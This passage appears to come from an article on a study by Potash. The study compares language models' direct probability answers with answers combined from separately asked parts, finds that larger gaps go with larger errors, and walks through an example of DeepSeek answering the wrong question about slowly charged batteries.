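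For every model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the combined one were associated with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Direct answers with a large gap were between 2.2 and 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a small gap, although two of the models had very few large gaps.

Potash points out that part of this is arithmetic, since two estimates of the same number cannot be far apart and both be close to the truth. Which estimate was worse depended on the model. When the model was clearly inconsistent, its combined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

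A small gap between the two answers is much weaker evidence. Claude Opus 5.5's two answers differed by only about 2 percentage points on average, but its typical error was equivalent to about 9 points for a probability near 50%. DeepSeek V4-Pro was slightly less consistent and just as accurate. Some of the error is hard to attribute to the models, because many problems used words such as "usually" and the models had to guess the number each word stood for.

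The check also caught a model answering the wrong question. One problem described 300 batteries from two production lines, some charged slowly and some quickly. Potash asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. The right answer was 60.5%, but DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the share that kept their capacity among the batteries technicians had chosen to charge slowly. That share was higher because most of those batteries came from the older line, where slow charging worked better.

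DeepSeek got every part of the calculation right when asked separately, and the parts combined to 60.5%, which contradicted its answer of 67.35%. But if it had made the same mistake about the production lines, giving each line's share of the slowly charged batteries instead of its share of all 300, the parts would have combined to exactly 67.35% and the check would not have revealed the mistake.
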